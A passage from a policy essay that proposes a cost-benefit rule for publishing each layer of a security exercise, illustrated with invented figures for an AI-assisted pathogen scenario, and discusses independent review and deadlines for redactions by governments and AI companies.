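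### A rule for each layer

Organisers could decide about each disclosure layer separately, and publish it when

*G* > Δ*p* × *H*

Here *G* is the expected gain from publishing, which comes from readers correcting mistakes or using the material. *H* is the harm if somebody misuses the material, and Δ*p* is how much publishing raises the chance of misuse.

The expected cost of publishing part of an exercise depends on how much publication raises the chance of an attack. Suppose a government rehearses the release of a pathogen that somebody designed with help from an AI model. Officials think there is a 1% chance of such an attack in the next ten years, and that it would do £100 billion of damage. If releasing the storyline raises the chance to 1.0001%, the added chance is one in a million and the expected cost of publishing is £100,000. An official who multiplied the full 1% by the damage would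 get £1 billion and might withhold everything, but that 1% chance exists whether or not anyone publishes.

The numbers below are invented, and the harm is £100 billion throughout.

| Layer | Gain from publishing | Added chance of misuse | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and types of participant | £0.5m | None | None | Publish |
| Storyline: what officials learn, and when | £5m | 1 in 1,000,000 | £0.1m | Publish |
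| Technical annex: the pathogen, and how AI helped | £3m | 1 in 10,000 | £10m | Withhold |
| Rules, including the infection rate | £4m | 1 in 1,000,000 | £0.1m | Publish |
| General findings about preparedness | £20m | 1 in 20,000 | £5m | Publish |
| A finding that names an unrepaired gap | £10m | 1 in 2,000 | £50m | Withhold for now |
| Follow-up on finished repairs | £6m | 1 in 1,000,000 | £0.1m | Publish |

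The gap might be that a laboratory supplier skips its checks on customers. Once the supplier fixes this, the added chance might fall to one in a million, and publishing would be worthwhile even if the delay halved the gain.

Organisers should assess the release of players' decisions differently, because it mainly endangers careers and future candour. Suppose that naming the players has a 50% chance of ruining the next exercise, which would be worth £4 million. The expected loss is £2 million, probably more than readers would gain from the names, so the organisers should publish an anonymous summary.

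Showing the technical annex to three outside biologists in confidence would be better than either publishing or withholding it. If the biologists supplied £2 million of the £3 million gain, and there was a 1% chance that the annex leaked through them, the expected harm would be 1% of £10 million, or £0.1 million. Confidential review would be better than withholding the annex unless the chance of a leak rose above 20%.

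### Which number changes the answer

Publishing the storyline would still be right if the added chance were almost 50 times higher, and the same is true of the rules at almost 40 times. For the general findings, the margin is a factor of only four, so that decision deserves most of the debate.

The size of the harm matters more. If it were £1 trillion, the organisers would have to withhold the general findings. If it were £10 trillion, which a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 could plausibly cost, they would withhold everything except the first row. But these results assume that only the harm changes. If the pandemic would be 100 times worse, fixing a mistake in the plan for dealing with it should also be worth much more. If the gain from publishing the rules also grew 100-fold, it would be £400 million, against an expected harm of £10 million.

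A deeper problem is that nobody can tell an added chance of one in a million from one in 100,000. It is probably better to ask which step of an attack a given paragraph would make easier. A rule about when the referees let ministers close schools doesn't make any step easier, so disclosing it adds no risk, however terrible the pathogen. Asking this also encourages organisers to split a layer when only two of its pages are dangerous.

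### When embarrassment looks like a hazard

The main objection is that the organisation with the most to hide usually makes the estimates. An official who dislikes the general findings can raise the added chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4,000, and nobody could prove the official wrong. This raises the expected harm to £25 million, which is enough to change the decision to secrecy.

Outsiders face the same difficulty with Anthropic's redactions. Releasing information that speeds up other AI developers could make the world less safe. But a company that cared only about profit would want to remove the same information, which White's letter also calls "highly commercially sensitive". The unflattering finding about the warning threshold is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply hiding embarrassing findings, but only people who have seen the redacted evidence can judge the redactions.

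Fixed deadlines for disclosure would help, provided the organisation can't move them. The UK government avoided Hallett's three-month limit by adding a phase to Exercise Pegasus, so the deadline should be counted from the last day of play in each phase. Once it passes, anything without a written reason for secrecy should be published automatically.

The reason given for a redaction should name the step of an attack that the passage would help with, and include a date for reviewing the redaction. METR found a few of Anthropic's redactions difficult even to describe without revealing their contents. In such cases, the full reason should go to a reviewer who can read both the redacted and unredacted versions.

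Someone outside the organisation also needs to hear appeals over redactions. Transluce can take such disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the same organisation. For a government exercise, an auditor such as GAO or a committee of legislators with security clearance could hear appeals. Whoever hears them will need the legal power to see the whole file. Without it, the British MPs could only ask Anthropic, which refused.
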